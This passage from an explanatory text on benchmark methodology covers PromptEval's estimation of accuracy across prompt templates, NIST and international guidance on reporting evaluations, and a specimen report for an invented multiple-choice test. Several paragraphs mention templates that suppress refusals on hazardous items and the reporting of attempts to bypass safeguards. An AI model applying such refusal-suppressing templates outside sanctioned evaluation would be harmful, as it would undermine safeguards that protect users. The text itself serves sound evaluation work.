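The evaluator first picks pairs of templates and items so that each template appears about equally often, and so does each item. With 1,000 answers, as many as two ordinary runs produce, each template would get ten items. Estimating a template's accuracy from those ten answers alone would leave an error of about 15 points. PromptEval therefore fits *θ* and *β* to all 1,000 answers together, predicts the missing results and combines them with the observed ones to estimate each template's accuracy.

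The evaluator can then report quantiles of the scores across templates. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get. On MMLU, they accurately estimated quantiles over 100 templates using about as many model answers as two ordinary runs. Estimating the median took fewer answers than estimating the extremes. The upper end matters most when looking for hidden knowledge, so it is worth running the templates that PromptEval ranks highest in full on fresh items.

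They also ran all 100 templates on MMLU with 15 open models. Averaged over the 57 subjects, the differences between templates were fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst template averaged around 10 points for most models. Some of that gap is noise from having fewer questions, but a test of one hazardous subject is more like a single MMLU subject than the whole benchmark.

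PromptEval's formula assumes that a template makes every item easier or harder by the same amount on the logit scale. A template that suppresses refusals breaks this assumption because it raises scores on hazardous items but has little effect on harmless ones. Fitting the two groups of items separately would avoid the worst of the error. The estimates cover only the templates on the evaluator's list, so the evaluator has to say where the list came from.

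### Official guidance on disclosure

The US standards agency NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The guide describes voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results.

In separate statistical work, NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks using mixed models, which estimate several sources of variation at once. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy and warns that the two may need different calculations. The distinction matters for letter scores because, under one setup, the accuracy on 500 particular items is known almost exactly, and the 2.2-point error arises only when the evaluator generalises to other items of the same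 kind.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, published a more detailed guide in July 2026. The guide builds on the NIST draft and a protocol from the UK AI Security Institute. The network asks evaluators to report standard errors or intervals and to keep full logs with the model version, provider, prompt templates, scoring configuration and other settings. It also asks them to say whether the model's safeguards were on and to describe any attempts to bypass them.

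Evaluators who adjust a test to improve a model's performance should record every change, including settings they later discarded, along with the reason for it and its effect. The network considers tuning on the items used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for first trials, 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score.

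Those proportions leave few items for the final score when the test is small. With 500 items, the score would be based on only 100 to 150, with a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items matters more. To choose among only three templates, it is enough to split the items in half, choose a template on one half and score it on the other, then swap the halves and repeat. All 500 items then still count towards the result.

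The provider and numerical precision also belong in the report, because companies sometimes serve the same model in compressed form. Han found that one 4-bit format raised by 3.1 percentage points the share of ambiguous questions the Korean model answered, while another compressed format made no detectable difference.

### A specimen report

Describing the order scheme and the scoring rule takes only a few sentences. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) report taking the logits of the four option letters at the first predicted token and applying softmax. They repeated this until each option had appeared once in each position, then averaged the probabilities. Their appendix contains the exact prompt. A report on a test of hidden knowledge should also give the option mass.

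The specimen below describes the invented test, with template 2 as the chosen template. Its text is:

```
The following is a multiple-choice question.
Reply with a single letter.

Question: {question}
A. {first option}
B. {second option}
C. {third option}
D. {fourth option}
Answer:
```

The evaluator sends this as a user message in the model's own chat format, without a system prompt, and reads the probabilities at the first token of the reply.

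| Entry | What to state | Specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | One setup, a family average or the best elicited | Best of three templates, averaged over four rotations |
| Model | Version, precision, provider and safeguards | Chat model with 8 billion parameters, 16-bit weights, run locally, safety tuning in place |
| Items | Number, exclusions and related groups | 500 four-option items, none excluded, no related groups |
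| Scoring rule | What the evaluator compares, and at which token | Letter scoring at the first token, adding each label's probabilities with and without a leading space |
| Exact template | Full text, including spaces and chat format | Printed above, with the other two in an appendix |
| Order scheme | Which orders, and how they are combined | All four cyclic rotations, with accuracy calculated for each and then averaged |
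| Input length | Range in tokens, padding and worked examples | 85 to 310 tokens, median 140, no padding or examples |
| Option mass | Typical value, and the value on refused items | Median 0.96, or 0.91 on items refused in free text |
| Refusals in free text | Rate, and how the evaluator measured it | 38 percent of the items without options, one reply each at temperature 1 |
| Chance level | Guessing, and accuracy without the question | 25 percent by guessing, 31 percent from the options alone |
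| Result | Accuracy, standard error and interval | 63 percent, standard error 1.8 clustered by item, interval 59.5 to 66.5 |
| Spread | Variation over orders and templates | 59 to 66 percent over the labels; template means 57, 60 and 63; all twelve runs 51 to 66 |
| Item-level results | All-rotations accuracy and flip rate | 46 percent right in every rotation, flip rate 42 percent |
| Setups tried | Everything tested, including what was dropped | Three templates in four rotations, and one earlier wording dropped after five separate trial items because its option mass was below 0.1 |
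| Choice of setup | Rule, and the items used for it | Highest mean on one half of the items, scored on the other half, then swapped; template 2 won both times |

Even a one-sentence report can include what was measured and the error. For example, "The model answered 63 percent of 500 items correctly with the best of three templates, averaged over four option orders, with a standard error of 1.8 points and a chance level of 25 percent."
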